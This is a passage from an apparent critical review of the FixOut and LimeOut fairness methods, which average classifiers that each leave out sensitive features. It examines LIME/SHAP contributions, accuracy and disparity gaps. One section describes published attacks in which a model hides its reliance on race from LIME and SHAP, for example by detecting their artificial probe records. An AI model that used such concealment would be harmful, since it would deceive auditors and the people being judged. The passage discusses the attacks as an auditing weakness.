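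Positive and negative totals from different runs cancel in these averages, just as contributions do within a single total. Cancellation could account for some of the very small numbers for the weighted average, so the 13 per cent figure may exaggerate that method's effect.

In one set of experiments, described in an appendix, Alves applied the method to logistic regression models of the COMPAS data and of crime rates in American communities. Alves reports no decrease in either the contributions or the rankings, and does not explain why.

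### Why a contribution can rise

The clearest increases were in the bagging models trained on the Adult data, where the average contribution of sex rose from 2.11 to 3.03 with LIME and from 4.10 to 5.25 with SHAP. It also rose with the weighted average, to 2.57 with LIME and 4.47 with SHAP.

Race seldom reached the top ten in these models, so a typical ensemble had three members: one without marital status, one without sex and one without either. Only the member without marital status used sex. For sex to have a SHAP contribution of 5.25 in the ensemble, its contribution in that member had to be about 15.8, almost four times the 4.10 in the original model. The LIME figures imply a ratio of a little over four.

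The likely reason is that sex and marital status carry some of the same information, since most of the married people in Adult are men. Sex adds little to a model that already uses marital status, but becomes a useful substitute when marital status is removed.

A linear model shows how this can outweigh the dilution. Suppose that marital status *m* and sex *s* are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.4, and that the original model's score is

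$$0.30m+0.05s$$

If the software removes *m* and retrains the model, the coefficient of *s* becomes its old value plus the part of *m*'s effect that *s* can reproduce:

$$0.05+0.4\times0.30=0.17$$

The other two members don't use sex, so its average coefficient in the ensemble is 0.17/3 = 0.057, slightly more than the original 0.05. Removing sex raises the coefficient of marital status only slightly, to 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 in the one member that uses it, so its average is 0.107, or 36 per cent of the original. The pattern is the same in the bagging models, where SHAP's total for marital status, by far the more important of the two features, fell from 98.35 to 31.51, or 32 per cent of the original.

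An ensemble relies on a feature more than the original model did if the members that keep the feature use it more than (*i* + 1)/(*i* − 1) times as heavily as the original, where *i* is the number of flagged features. The threshold is 3 times for two flagged features, 2 times for three and only 1.33 times for seven. Flagging more features therefore weakens the reduction from averaging, and a smaller increase in use after retraining is enough to cancel it.

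A sensitive feature that the original model hardly used can also become more important. In the first FixOut paper, Alves and colleagues list SHAP contributions for a bagging model of the law school data. Sex and family income were among the top ten of its 11 features, and race ranked last. After the intervention, sex had left the top ten and race had risen to ninth. Two of the ensemble's three classifiers still used race, because the software had removed it only from the last one.

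A model can come to rely more on features outside the user's list in the same way. In the same paper's AdaBoost model of Adult, the value for marital status shrank from −2.57 to −0.16, while relationship, which records whether someone is a husband or wife, rose from fifth place to first.

### Measurements on words

The tweet classifiers provide a second test of the formula, with longer lists of features. Alves and colleagues began with three spellings of a racial slur and a random forest, and used SHAP to measure each word's average contribution over 50 runs. The formula predicts that half of each contribution will remain. The contributions actually fell much further, to 24, 21 and 8 per cent of their original values, and the words dropped from 14th, 12th and 7th place in the vocabulary to 30th, 29th and 55th.

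With seven words and no grouping, the intervention had little effect. On average, the words kept 85 per cent of their contributions to the original random forest, as reported in the thesis, while the formula predicted 75 per cent. With three groups, the contributions fell to between 4 and 43 per cent, below the predicted 50 per cent. The paper's table for this experiment compares the ungrouped ensemble with the grouped one, so it shows the benefit of grouping, not the intervention's total effect.

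The thesis repeats the grouped experiment with eight words, four algorithms and both explanation methods. LIME's results match the prediction well. For logistic regression with randomly sampled tweets, the words kept between 42 and 60 per cent of their original contributions, 50 per cent on average. The retrained models seem to have compensated little here, probably because few tweets contain two of these words, so one cannot easily substitute for another.

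SHAP's results for the same models do not match. Five of the eight words kept between 8 and 34 per cent, two fell out of the 500 most important words, and one was never among them. Exact Shapley values could fall this far only if the ensemble members that still included a word had nearly stopped using it, and there is no sign of that in the LIME results. Estimation error is a more likely cause, because SHAP has to estimate contributions for more than 2,000 features from a limited number of altered copies of the input.

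One spelling of the slur rose in SHAP's ranking after the intervention in every combination of the four algorithms and two sampling methods. In the random forest with submodular pick, for example, it rose from 18th to 12th place, although its contribution fell from 0.155 to 0.067. It rose because the contributions of the words above it fell even more. LIME never ranked this word higher in the ensemble than in the original model.

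The method's test for unfairness uses feature ranks. A sensitive feature can rise in the ranking while the model relies on it less, and it can leave the top ten because other features have become more important. Alves also reports how often a sensitive feature appears in the top ten as evidence of improvement. For AdaBoost on the German data with LIME, the combined sex and marital status column appeared in the top ten for 17 of 50 original models and 8 of 50 ensembles, but these counts do not show how much the models' reliance on it changed.

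FixOut-NN provides the cleanest test of dilution because it involves no retraining. Six of the eight words kept between 65 and 67 per cent of their original contributions, and the other two kept 78 and 79 per cent. We would expect such similar percentages if a third of the ensemble's filters removed each word and nothing else changed. The percentages varied far more between features in the retrained ensembles.

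### Can a list of contributions show that a model is fair?

The method uses LIME or SHAP first to decide whether the original model needs changing and then to judge the result. Both uses require contributions that are stable and reflect what the model does.

Whether a model passes the check can depend heavily on the user's choice of *k*. In their second LimeOut paper, Alves and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the HMDA mortgage data, and all four passed with *k* at 10. When they raised *k* to 15, they wrote that the bagging model failed, and their results treat the AdaBoost and random forest models as having failed too. Only logistic regression still passed.

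The bagging model had not changed. It first passed at *k* = 10 because ethnicity ranked 9th and race 12th, so only one sensitive feature was in the top 10, and LimeOut's rule required two to fail a model. Under the later one-feature rule, the same model would have failed at 10 as well.

Changing the explanation method had an even larger effect. When the group used SHAP in the first FixOut paper, all four kinds of HMDA model failed with *k* = 10. For the bagging model, SHAP ranked race third and sex fourth, while LIME had ranked race twelfth and left sex out of the top 15.

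The averages in Alves's thesis contain more disagreements of this kind:

| Random forest and feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, foreign worker | 23.00 | 0.00 |
| Law school, race | −43.64 | −0.18 |
| Adult, marital status | 8.10 | −23.29 |

LIME and SHAP rank the sensitive features differently, in addition to the difference in size expected from their different scales. In the law school models, LIME ranked race as the most important of the three sensitive features by a wide margin, while SHAP ranked it as the least important. A user checking whether these models relied on race would get opposite answers from the two methods.

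Repeating the check can also change the verdict. Alves trained 50 bagging models on the German data and chose *k* with Find-K at its most lenient setting, which gave an average *k* of 9.9 or 10. These are the numbers of models that failed:

| Explanation method | Random sample | Submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 33 | 41 |
| SHAP | 37 | 45 |

A developer who trained one such model and checked it once would have had a 34 per cent chance of passing with LIME and a random sample, but only a 10 per cent chance with SHAP and submodular pick. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models, because each run trained a new one. The rest comes from the explanations. Alves acknowledges that running LIME or SHAP again with the same settings can give a different explanation, and that a slight change to someone's record can change the explanation completely.

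The Lorraine group thought LIME was the more stable of the two methods, on both tabular data and text. But a stable method could still give the same wrong ranking every time. None of these experiments used a model whose true reliance on each feature was known in advance, so we cannot tell from them which method was right when the two disagreed.

The evidence that averaging reduces a model's use of a sensitive feature is stronger than the evidence that any single model passes or fails. Contributions fell in most of the comparisons, under both methods and by roughly the predicted amount, and the arithmetic of averaging gives an independent reason to expect this. Pass or fail verdicts on individual models don't have this support.

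### Models that hide what they use

Errors in the explanations can also be deliberate. In 2020, researchers published two ways to build a model that discriminates without its explanations showing it.

One method fine-tunes a trained model with an added penalty for responding to small changes in a chosen feature. Accuracy hardly changes, but several popular explanation methods then give the feature low importance. The model can still treat groups differently, because its predictions can depend on a feature even if they are insensitive to small changes in it.

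The other method exploits the altered records that LIME and SHAP create. LIME and SHAP change some values in a person's record without checking that the result makes sense, so they might produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. As Alves explains, an attacker can train a model to tell such records from real ones. A dishonest lender could then use software that decides by race when an application looks real and by credit history when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly query the software with artificial records, so they make it appear to rely on credit history.

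An honest developer who checks their own model has no reason to do this. The attacks matter when someone else does the checking, such as a regulator or a bank that has bought the model from a supplier. They defeat FixOut at its first stage, because a model built to hide its use of race passes the check and FixOut never builds an ensemble. Alves accepts that FixOut is as vulnerable as the explanation methods it uses, and suggests trying newer versions of LIME and SHAP that give a range for each contribution instead of a single number. These would help with random variation, but Alves notes that they remain open to attack if they create artificial records in the same way.

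Alves and colleagues responded to the first attack by also measuring outcomes, calculating demographic parity, equal opportunity and three other measures for the original models and the ensembles. This was sensible because outcome measures use the model's decisions about real people. If a model behaves well only on artificial records, these measures would still show any gap between groups that its hidden rule produced.

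Outcome measures cannot replace a test of whether a model relies on a sensitive feature, since a model can pass one and fail the other. LimeOut's first stage still used only the LIME ranking to decide whether to intervene, so a model with a large gap in outcomes between groups would get no intervention if its sensitive features ranked low.

### Scoring a feature by what its removal does

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose a score that connects features to outcomes directly. They train a model with a feature and another without it, and compare the disparity of the two. If *h* is any measure of disparity, the score for feature *j* is

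$$\rho(j)=h(\text{model without }j)-h(\text{model with }j)$$

The score is negative if removing the feature lowers disparity, which means the feature makes the model less fair, and positive if removing it raises disparity. In a second version, the researchers shuffle the feature's values among people instead of deleting the feature, then retrain the model on the shuffled data.

The first test of both versions used artificial data with a known right answer. The data had 1,000 people and ten features. Five features affected the outcome, and two of those five also differed between the groups. Both versions correctly gave those two features strongly negative scores.

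Retraining a model for every feature takes a lot of computation when there are many features, so the researchers trained 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the columns. They scored each feature by subtracting the average disparity of all the forests from the average disparity of those that lacked the feature. The forests are feature-ablated classifiers, but the researchers used them to measure each feature's effect, not to make decisions.

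On Adult, with sex as the protected feature, the most harmful input was the one that records whether someone is a husband. Hours worked per week increased disparity too, but it was also important for accuracy. In the German data, loan duration and credit amount helped accuracy without harming fairness. (The German results depend on the unreliable sex labels described earlier.)

Unlike the score, LIME and SHAP measure how a feature affects predictions regardless of the result for each group. Loan duration, for example, can contribute heavily to predictions without affecting disparity. An input such as "husband" can deserve attention even if nobody listed it as sensitive. The first version of the score also uses no artificial records, so a model gains no advantage from being able to recognise them. However, computing the score requires retraining the model, which an outside inspector may not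 be able to do.

Its main weakness is that it can underrate correlated features. Suppose a model uses both sex and "husband", and either one is enough to produce the same gap. Removing either one alone leaves the gap unchanged, so both get scores near zero. Little and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the shuffling version and suggest shuffling related features together. This should be less of a problem for the small forests, since a forest that lacks one of the two features usually lacks the other. But their scores describe models with a fifth of the inputs, which may behave differently from the model in use.

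FixOut could calculate the basic score with almost no extra computation, because it already trains a member without each flagged feature. The developer would only need to compare that member's disparity with the original model's. If the member's disparity were smaller, the feature it was trained without would be worth removing. If removing each feature separately changed nothing but the member trained without any of them had a much smaller disparity, the sensitive features would be substituting for one another. Averaging would then be a poor remedy if most members kept some of those features.

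## Does the ensemble stay as accurate as the original model?

In most published comparisons on tabular data, the ensemble's accuracy is within one percentage point of the original model's. Bagging models gain the most, and the largest loss is about four points. It is unclear whether the gains have anything to do with leaving out sensitive features.

### The only three-way comparison

A proper test compares the ensemble with both the original model and the fully ablated one. Only Bhargava and colleagues published all three figures. They used 80 per cent of each dataset for training and 20 per cent for testing. Because one class was much rarer than the other, they added artificial examples of it to the training data with SMOTE, a technique that builds each new example by blending similar real ones. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

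| | Original model | Fully ablated model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.65 | 81.97 | 84.18 |
| Adult, random forest | 83.49 | 81.6 | 83.86 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.67 | 69 | 74.67 |

In all three cases, deleting the features lowered accuracy, and the ensemble was at least as accurate as the original model. This is the result the method is meant to produce, but three cases are not many, and two of them have problems.

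The German test set is small. A fifth of the German data is 200 people, but a single test on 200 people can't give an accuracy of 74.67 per cent, because each person counts for half a point. That score matches 224 correct predictions out of 300, so the researchers either tested on 30 per cent of the data or averaged several runs. On 300 people, the fully ablated model's drop to 69 per cent amounts to 17 more mistakes. Accuracy measured on so few people has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so another random split could have given a much smaller drop or a larger one.

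The other is the 1.5-point gain for logistic regression on Adult, which may come from the threshold. Bhargava and colleagues tuned the thresholds of their logistic regressions to maximise the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) against recall (the true positive rate). The threshold that maximises F1 often doesn't maximise accuracy. They don't say which threshold the ensemble used, and one different from the original model's could have raised accuracy without improving the probabilities. In the group's next two studies, which kept the default settings, the ensemble didn't improve the accuracy of logistic regression on Adult.

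### Larger experiments

In three later studies, the Lorraine group trained on 70 per cent of the data and tested on 30 per cent, balanced the training data with SMOTE, and left the algorithms at the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. Alves and colleagues ran each experiment 10 times with the simple average for the second LimeOut paper, and 30 times with SHAP and the weighted average for the first FixOut paper. For the thesis, Alves ran each experiment 50 times with both averages. None of the three studies gives the accuracy of the fully ablated model, although every ensemble contains one.

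The table gives the average change in accuracy from original model to ensemble, in percentage points, across the datasets in each study.

| Study and averaging rule | Bagging | Random forest | AdaBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second LimeOut paper, simple | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| First FixOut paper, weighted (SHAP) | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Thesis, simple | +1.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
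| Thesis, weighted (SHAP) | +1.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Thesis, weighted (LIME) | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The second LimeOut paper reports accuracies on Adult of 0.808 for the original random forest and 0.845 for the logistic regression, while the first FixOut paper reports 0.846 for the random forest and 0.807 for the logistic regression. The LimeOut paper almost certainly swapped the two columns, so the first row of the table swaps them back.

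In the second LimeOut paper, Alves and colleagues call all the differences in accuracy statistically negligible, but bagging's gain on Adult (0.841 to 0.849) was four times the standard deviation between runs. In the first FixOut paper, AdaBoost's gain on Adult was significant at the 0.001 level, though it was only 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 people in a test set of 9,768. Repeating an experiment makes very small differences detectable, but it also makes them look more certain than they are, because every run reshuffles the same records and so the runs are not independent.

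### The losses on the law school data

The averages for the thesis hide a split between datasets. On Adult and German credit, every ensemble was at least as accurate as its original model. On the law school data, several were worse:

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple | Weighted (SHAP) | Weighted (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 85.4 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Random forest | 85.1 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
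| AdaBoost | 84.0 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Logistic regression | 75.3 | 74.4 | 71.4 | 72.9 |

In Alves's table, the law school results were statistically significant for all four algorithms, but AdaBoost and logistic regression lost accuracy under every averaging rule. This contradicts Alves's claim that the ensembles "improve, or at least maintain" accuracy and precision wherever the results were significant. Alves used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which only checks whether at least one of several methods differs from the others, not which one differs or whether the difference is an improvement.

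The largest loss was in logistic regression under the SHAP-weighted average. Its recall fell from 0.833 to 0.758, while its precision rose from 0.855 to 0.867. Together with the accuracy, these figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened to every 1,000 students, of whom about 801 passed the bar exam:

| | Original | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, model predicts a pass | 667 | 607 |
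| Failed, model predicts a fail | 86 | 106 |
| Correct predictions | 753 | 713 |

At the default threshold, the ensemble wrongly predicted failure for 60 more law students who passed than the original model did, and it correctly identified 20 more who failed. At least part of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from a shift towards predicting failure, which a lower threshold for predicting a pass might reverse.

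For AdaBoost and logistic regression, the weighted averages lost more accuracy than the simple average. The weighted rule gives more weight to the member trained without race, sex and family income, which could explain the larger loss if removing all three together reduces accuracy here. Alves gives no separate figures for that member, so this is a guess.

With the simple average, bagging's accuracy on Adult rose from 0.830 to 0.842 and its precision from 0.642 to 0.684, but its recall fell from 0.669 to 0.645. Per 1,000 people, the ensemble wrongly labelled about 18 fewer as high earners but missed about 6 more actual high earners. Alves acknowledges that recall fell in the experiments with significant results.

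### Tweets and Russian life histories

On the tweet data, all four ensembles were slightly less accurate than their original models. Accuracy fell from 0.928 to 0.921 for logistic regression, from 0.947 to 0.941 for bagging, from 0.952 to 0.949 for AdaBoost and from 0.953 to 0.951 for random forest. It also fell from 0.947 to 0.939 for FixOut-NN, the version for neural networks. Alves considers performance unchanged, which is reasonable for differences this small.

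Emmanuel and Mitrofanova, researchers outside the Lorraine group, also found little change in accuracy when they applied LimeOut to the Russian part of the Generations and Gender Survey (*Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography*, 2022). Their data cover 4,857 people interviewed in 2004, 2007 and 2011. The models predicted whether a person had divorced after a first marriage, was religious, had started a first job or had completed their education. The sensitive features included gender, first partnership and the breakup of that partnership.

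| Original → ensemble | Bagging | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 0.909 → 0.910 | 0.918 → 0.914 | 0.901 → 0.901 |
| Religiosity | 0.828 → 0.836 | 0.841 → 0.841 | 0.801 → 0.801 |
| First job | 0.924 → 0.928 | 0.940 → 0.942 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Education | 0.891 → 0.894 | 0.902 → 0.902 | 0.845 → 0.845 |

Logistic regression's accuracy was unchanged to three decimal places for religiosity, first job and education. As in the Lorraine results, bagging gained a little accuracy and the other models hardly changed. The largest gain, for religiosity, amounts to about 12 more people classified correctly in a test set of about 1,457.

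This replication deserves only modest weight. Emmanuel and Mitrofanova do not say how many runs their averages cover. They also print the same LIME contributions, to six decimal places, for all four outcomes. Four models trained to predict different things are very unlikely to produce identical explanations, so at least three of the tables are probably wrong. The error doesn't directly affect the accuracy figures, but it makes the whole analysis less trustworthy.

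### Accuracy compared with what?

If the original model was a poor classifier, an ensemble that matches its accuracy can be poor too. The table compares the original models in Alves's thesis with a baseline that always predicts the more common class. The class shares are inferred from the accuracy, precision and recall reported in the thesis.

| Accuracy (%) | Always the common class | Logistic regression | Bagging | AdaBoost | Random forest |
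|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 76 | 67.1 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| German credit | about 70 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Law school | about 80 | 75.3 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On the Adult dataset, the logistic regression was nine points less accurate than predicting a low income for everybody. The SHAP-weighted ensemble raised the model's accuracy to 69.0 per cent, one of the larger gains in the thesis, but this was still seven points below that baseline.

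SMOTE accounts for some of this. A model trained on balanced classes predicts the rarer class more often, so it finds more of the rare cases but tends to be less accurate overall. A user may want that trade-off, since the rule that always predicts a low income never finds a high earner. But the logistic regression also performed badly compared with AdaBoost, which had the same balancing. It found 56 per cent of the high earners and wrongly labelled about 28 per cent of everyone else as high earners, while AdaBoost found 69 per cent and wrongly labelled about 10 per cent.

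The same kind of model had scored 80.7 per cent on Adult in the first FixOut paper, with nominally the same settings. Its accuracy on the law school data also dropped between the two studies, from 81.8 to 75.3 per cent. Something in the preparation or training must have changed, but Alves doesn't discuss it. A 14-point shift in the baseline is far larger than any effect of the ensemble, so the logistic regression results in the thesis are weak evidence on whether the ensemble stays as accurate.

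In the first study, when Bhargava and colleagues deleted all three sensitive features from the German data, accuracy fell to 69 per cent, slightly below the benchmark a lender would reach by calling everyone a good risk. Their random forest on the same data was further below it, at 59 per cent, before any intervention.

### Why an average can beat its members

For squared error, the difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0) multiplied by itself, there is an exact formula for how much an ensemble gains from its members' different mistakes. Let $P_t$ be the probability from member *t*, $w_t$ its weight, $\bar P$ the weighted average and *y* the outcome. For each member,

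$$P_t-y=(P_t-\bar P)+(\bar P-y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members makes the cross term vanish, because the members' deviations from their own average sum to zero. What remains is

$$(\bar P-y)^2=\sum_t w_t(P_t-y)^2-\sum_t w_t(P_t-\bar P)^2$$

The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their spread. The spread cannot be negative, so on this measure the ensemble is never worse than its average member.

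In the earlier example, the four members gave the applicant probabilities of 0.58, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.62 of earning more than $50,000. If she does earn that much, their squared errors are 0.176, 0.260, 0.281 and 0.144, which average 0.2155. The variance of their probabilities around the ensemble's 0.54 is 0.0039. Subtracting this from the average error gives the ensemble's squared error of 0.2116, which equals (1 − 0.54)².

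The original model is not a member of the ensemble, so the formula does not guarantee that the ensemble will beat it. Removing features usually makes each member somewhat less accurate than the original. If *L* is the average increase in error and *S* is the spread, or how much the members disagree, both averaged over many people, then the ensemble's error is the original's plus *L* − *S*. The ensemble is therefore more accurate than the original only if *S* is larger than *L*. This may be why the tweet classifiers lost accuracy. Slurs are strong evidence that a tweet is offensive, so members that cannot use them become considerably less accurate.

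Squared error and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose three members give a high earner probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 of having a high income. Two of the three are right at a threshold of 0.5, but their average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong. Its squared error is still lower than the members' average squared error, as it always is when their predictions differ.

### Would any ensemble have gained as much?

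Ensemble members can disagree because they have different input features or because training involves chance. Bagging and random forests resample the data at random, so two such models with the same input features still give somewhat different probabilities. Averaging removes part of this random variation. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) describes this effect as long established for bagging, boosting and random forests. It treats dropout, the technique behind LimeOut's name, as a substitute for such averaging that takes less computation in large neural networks.

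The bagging results look very much like this effect. By default, scikit-learn's bagging classifier averages only 10 trees. A FixOut ensemble with three flagged features contains four such classifiers, so it averages 40. If a single tree's prediction has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average of *B* trees is

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}$$

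More trees shrink only the second term. For bagging, going from 10 trees to 40 cuts it from 0.1 to 0.025 of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. A random forest has 100 trees by default, so its ensemble has 400, which cuts the term from 0.01 to 0.0025 of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. For the same $\sigma$ and $\rho$, the reduction is ten times as large for bagging. Logistic regression gets no such reduction, because training it twice on the same data gives the same model. The same is nearly true of AdaBoost at its default settings.

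Extra trees alone would therefore produce a large gain for bagging, a smaller one for random forests and almost none for the other two. The results roughly follow this order, but the explanation is inferred from the pattern and doesn't fit every result. On the law school data, random forests gained more than bagging in both 2020 papers that cover it. On Adult and German credit, even the improved bagging ensembles in the thesis were less accurate than an ordinary random forest with all its features. A developer who wanted more accuracy on those two datasets could have switched algorithms or used more trees.

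Two control ensembles would separate the effect of leaving out features from the effect of averaging. One has as many members as the FixOut ensemble but gives every member all the features. If it gains as much accuracy as the FixOut ensemble, the gain comes from averaging. The other is the same size but removes every sensitive feature from all its members, so they differ only through randomness in training. Neither the Lorraine group nor Emmanuel and Mitrofanova ran either control.

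Logistic regression is a partial exception. Training it repeatedly on the same data and features gives the same model, so an ensemble of logistic regressions with all the features is just the original model, and one with no sensitive features is just the fully ablated model. The first study's comparison therefore includes both controls for that algorithm. Its ensemble beat the fully ablated model by 2.2 points on Adult and 5.7 on German credit. This is the best evidence that mixing different inputs can help, but it is limited by the uncertain threshold and the small test set.

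For bagging and random forests, the second control matters most. With three sensitive features, it means training four models that use none of them, each with a different random seed, which takes no more computation than FixOut. If that ensemble were as accurate as FixOut's, accuracy would not justify letting any member use sex or race.

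## Does the ensemble reduce disparity between groups?

The published results show a modest reduction in disparity on one dataset and little change on the others. On the German credit data, the ensembles usually had smaller demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps than the original models, but their predictive equality gaps were no smaller. On the Adult and law school data, most gaps stayed about the same.

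The evidence comes from the second LimeOut paper, the first FixOut paper and Alves's thesis, the three studies that also tested accuracy most widely. The two papers use the four measures from the lender example and a fifth, equal accuracy, which is the difference between two groups in the share of predictions that are correct. The thesis uses only the demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps. The gaps appear as points on plots, not in tables, so readers mostly have to rely on the written descriptions.

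### Results by dataset

| | Second LimeOut paper | First FixOut paper | Alves's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Demographic parity and equal opportunity better, except for foreign workers | Both better; predictive equality roughly reversed | Both better; predictive equality not |
| Adult | Little change; equal opportunity worse for logistic regression on marital status | The same | No overall improvement; a few gaps better, two worse |
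| Law school | Little change; bagging better on race | No results | Little change |
| HMDA and Taiwanese credit | Small gaps before and after | No results | Small gaps before and after |

The improvements on German credit were probably small in absolute terms. The thesis plots equal opportunity gaps for that dataset on a scale from −0.05 to 0.05, so the original models had little disparity of this kind to remove. Alves points out that because predictive equality did not improve, the ensembles also came no closer to equalised odds, a stricter standard that requires both error-rate gaps to be zero.

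In the first FixOut paper, Alves and colleagues write that the ensembles behaved almost the opposite way to the original models on predictive equality, which suggests that some gaps changed sign. A gap that goes from −0.10 to +0.10 is just as large but now disadvantages the other group.

Judging by the scales of the plots, the Adult dataset had the largest demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, so it had the most room for improvement. Alves concludes that the ensembles "did not improve fairness metrics overall" on Adult. The exceptions were mostly random forests, which improved on all three measures for race and on equal opportunity for marital status. AdaBoost improved on equal opportunity for sex. For logistic regression, equal opportunity got worse for both marital status and race.

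On the law school data, Alves mentions only one visible change, in predictive equality between the sexes for random forests, and doesn't say whether it was for the better. The second LimeOut paper had reported that bagging improved both equal opportunity and predictive equality on race. Alves later ran bagging on the same dataset 50 times and found no significant difference on race for any measure. The later experiment therefore did not reproduce the improvement, though it differed from the first in also treating family income as sensitive.

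LimeOut flagged five of the eight models for the HMDA mortgages and the Taiwanese credit data as relying on sensitive features, and Alves and colleagues published gaps only for those five. They describe most of these gaps as already "rather fair" before the intervention, so the ensembles had little disparity to reduce. The thesis repeats these results in an appendix. Alves and colleagues published no gaps for the four HMDA models that failed the SHAP check in the first FixOut paper.

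### COMPAS and crime rates

A second appendix covers two more datasets, using only logistic regression. The first contains 5,915 black and white COMPAS defendants, and the model predicts whether each will violently reoffend within two years. The second describes 1,994 American communities, and the model predicts whether each has a high rate of violent crime. The communities are grouped by whether they have many or few non-white residents, and separately by whether the divorce rate among women is high or low.

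Alves plots the usual gaps for these models without saying whether the ensembles narrowed them. The appendix does print figures for calibration, the standard that people who receive about the same score should have the predicted outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. Alves sorts the scores into ten bins and gives a rate for each group in each bin. Averaging the differences between the two groups over the ten bins gives these results:

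| | Original model | FixOut ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Communities, by divorce rate | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 0.011 | 0.008 |

Alves rounds the rates to two decimal places, so three of the four changes are too small to mean anything. The fourth, for the divorce rate, comes from the two bins with the lowest scores. These ensembles also did not reduce the contributions of the sensitive features, so a large change in disparity would be surprising.

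### What the significance tests show

For each classifier, sensitive feature and measure, Alves compared four sets of 50 gaps: those from the original models, the simple average, the weighted average using LIME and the weighted average using SHAP. Alves then used the Kruskal-Wallis test, at 95 per cent confidence, to check whether the four sets differed. The table lists the measures for which they did. DP stands for demographic parity, EO for equal opportunity and PE for predictive equality. A dash means the feature reached the original model's top ten too rarely for Alves to run the test.

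| | AdaBoost | Bagging | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, sex and marital status | DP, EO, PE | none | DP, EO, PE | DP, EO |
| German, telephone | DP | none | DP, EO, PE | DP |
| German, foreign worker | none | – | – | – |
| Adult, marital status | none | DP, EO, PE | none | DP, EO, PE |
| Adult, race | none | – | none | DP, EO, PE |
| Adult, sex | DP, EO, PE | DP, PE | none | DP, EO, PE |
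| Law school, sex | DP, EO, PE | DP, EO, PE | DP, EO, PE | DP, EO, PE |
| Law school, race | none | none | DP, EO, PE | DP, EO |
| Law school, family income | none | none | none | DP, EO, PE |

Of the 96 tests, 50 were significant. If the ensembles had no effect, we would expect about five significant results by chance, so the ensembles changed some of the gaps. Of the 50 significant results, 20 involved random forests and 28 involved gaps between the sexes, if the combined column in the German data counts as sex.

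As with the accuracy results, a significant difference may not be an improvement, or large enough to matter. The difference can be significant when the gap between groups widens, when it changes from −0.05 to +0.05 without shrinking, or when two of the ensembles differ from each other but neither differs much from the original.

Alves's descriptions of the plots suggest that many of the differences were very small. On the law school data, 20 tests were significant, but Alves noticed a change in only one of those cases. On Adult, 17 were significant, and Alves describes five of these as improvements and the rest as unchanged. Alves also reports two deteriorations on Adult, both for logistic regression, but neither was significant, so they may have been due to chance.

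On German credit, ten of the 13 significant results were for demographic parity or equal opportunity, the measures that Alves says improved. The other three were for predictive equality, which didn't improve. About 15 of the 96 cases therefore have both a significant result and a reported improvement, ten on German credit and five on Adult.

A more informative test would compare the absolute size of each gap under an ensemble with its size under the original model trained on the same data split. The average difference across runs would show how much the ensemble reduced or increased disparity.

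### "Improves, or at least maintains"

The group's summaries are more favourable than these results. The second LimeOut paper reports "consistent improvements in most metrics with very few exceptions", but describes most gaps as unchanged on four of its five datasets. The first FixOut paper concludes that the method consistently improves or at least maintains fairness. It also mentions an empirical study on five datasets and consistent improvements in the same paragraph, but shows disparity results for only two datasets.

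Alves's thesis is more careful in places, saying that FixOut did not guarantee improvements in every case and that the question needs deeper study. It also describes any narrowing of the gaps as a side effect of reducing reliance on sensitive features, because the user cannot set FixOut to target a particular measure. Yet a few paragraphs after reporting that equal opportunity got worse for two logistic regressions, it too states that the ensembles improve or at least maintain demographic parity and equal opportunity.

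"Improves, or at least maintains" is a very low standard for an intervention against disparity, because a developer could meet it by leaving the original model unchanged. The standard is reasonable for accuracy, which the method is only supposed to preserve, but someone adopting a fairness method presumably wants to reduce disparity.

Even the claim that a gap was maintained needs more support than the lack of a significant difference. The researcher has to say how much widening would count as harmless, and then show that any widening was smaller than that. This is hard with small test sets. Suppose a German test set of 300 has 100 women and 200 men, 70 per cent of each group are good risks, and the model approves 85 per cent of them. The standard error of the equal opportunity gap is then

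$$\sqrt{0.85\times0.15\left(\frac{1}{70}+\frac{1}{140}\right)}=0.05$$

This is as large as the biggest gap marked on the thesis's plot for that dataset. Averaging over 50 runs gives a more stable estimate, but a bank that trained one ensemble and tested it once would have little idea whether it had narrowed the gap.

A researcher would need to choose the measure and the groups in advance to call the intervention a success, because with three measures and several sensitive features, some gaps will narrow by luck. The chosen gap should also shrink by an amount that matters to the people affected. For example, if a bank receives 10,000 applications a year from women, raising their approval rate by one percentage point means 100 more loans. The researcher should also report any gap that widened, because a bank might reasonably reject an ensemble that helped women at the expense of foreign workers.

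The result should also hold when the experimental set-up changes. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues warn in *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2025) that methods for reducing bias are sensitive to settings, random seeds and the choice of features, so comparing them in a single set-up can unfairly favour some of them. The Lorraine group varied the random split and the learning algorithm but used the default settings in all three studies.

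### Which errors did the researchers count?

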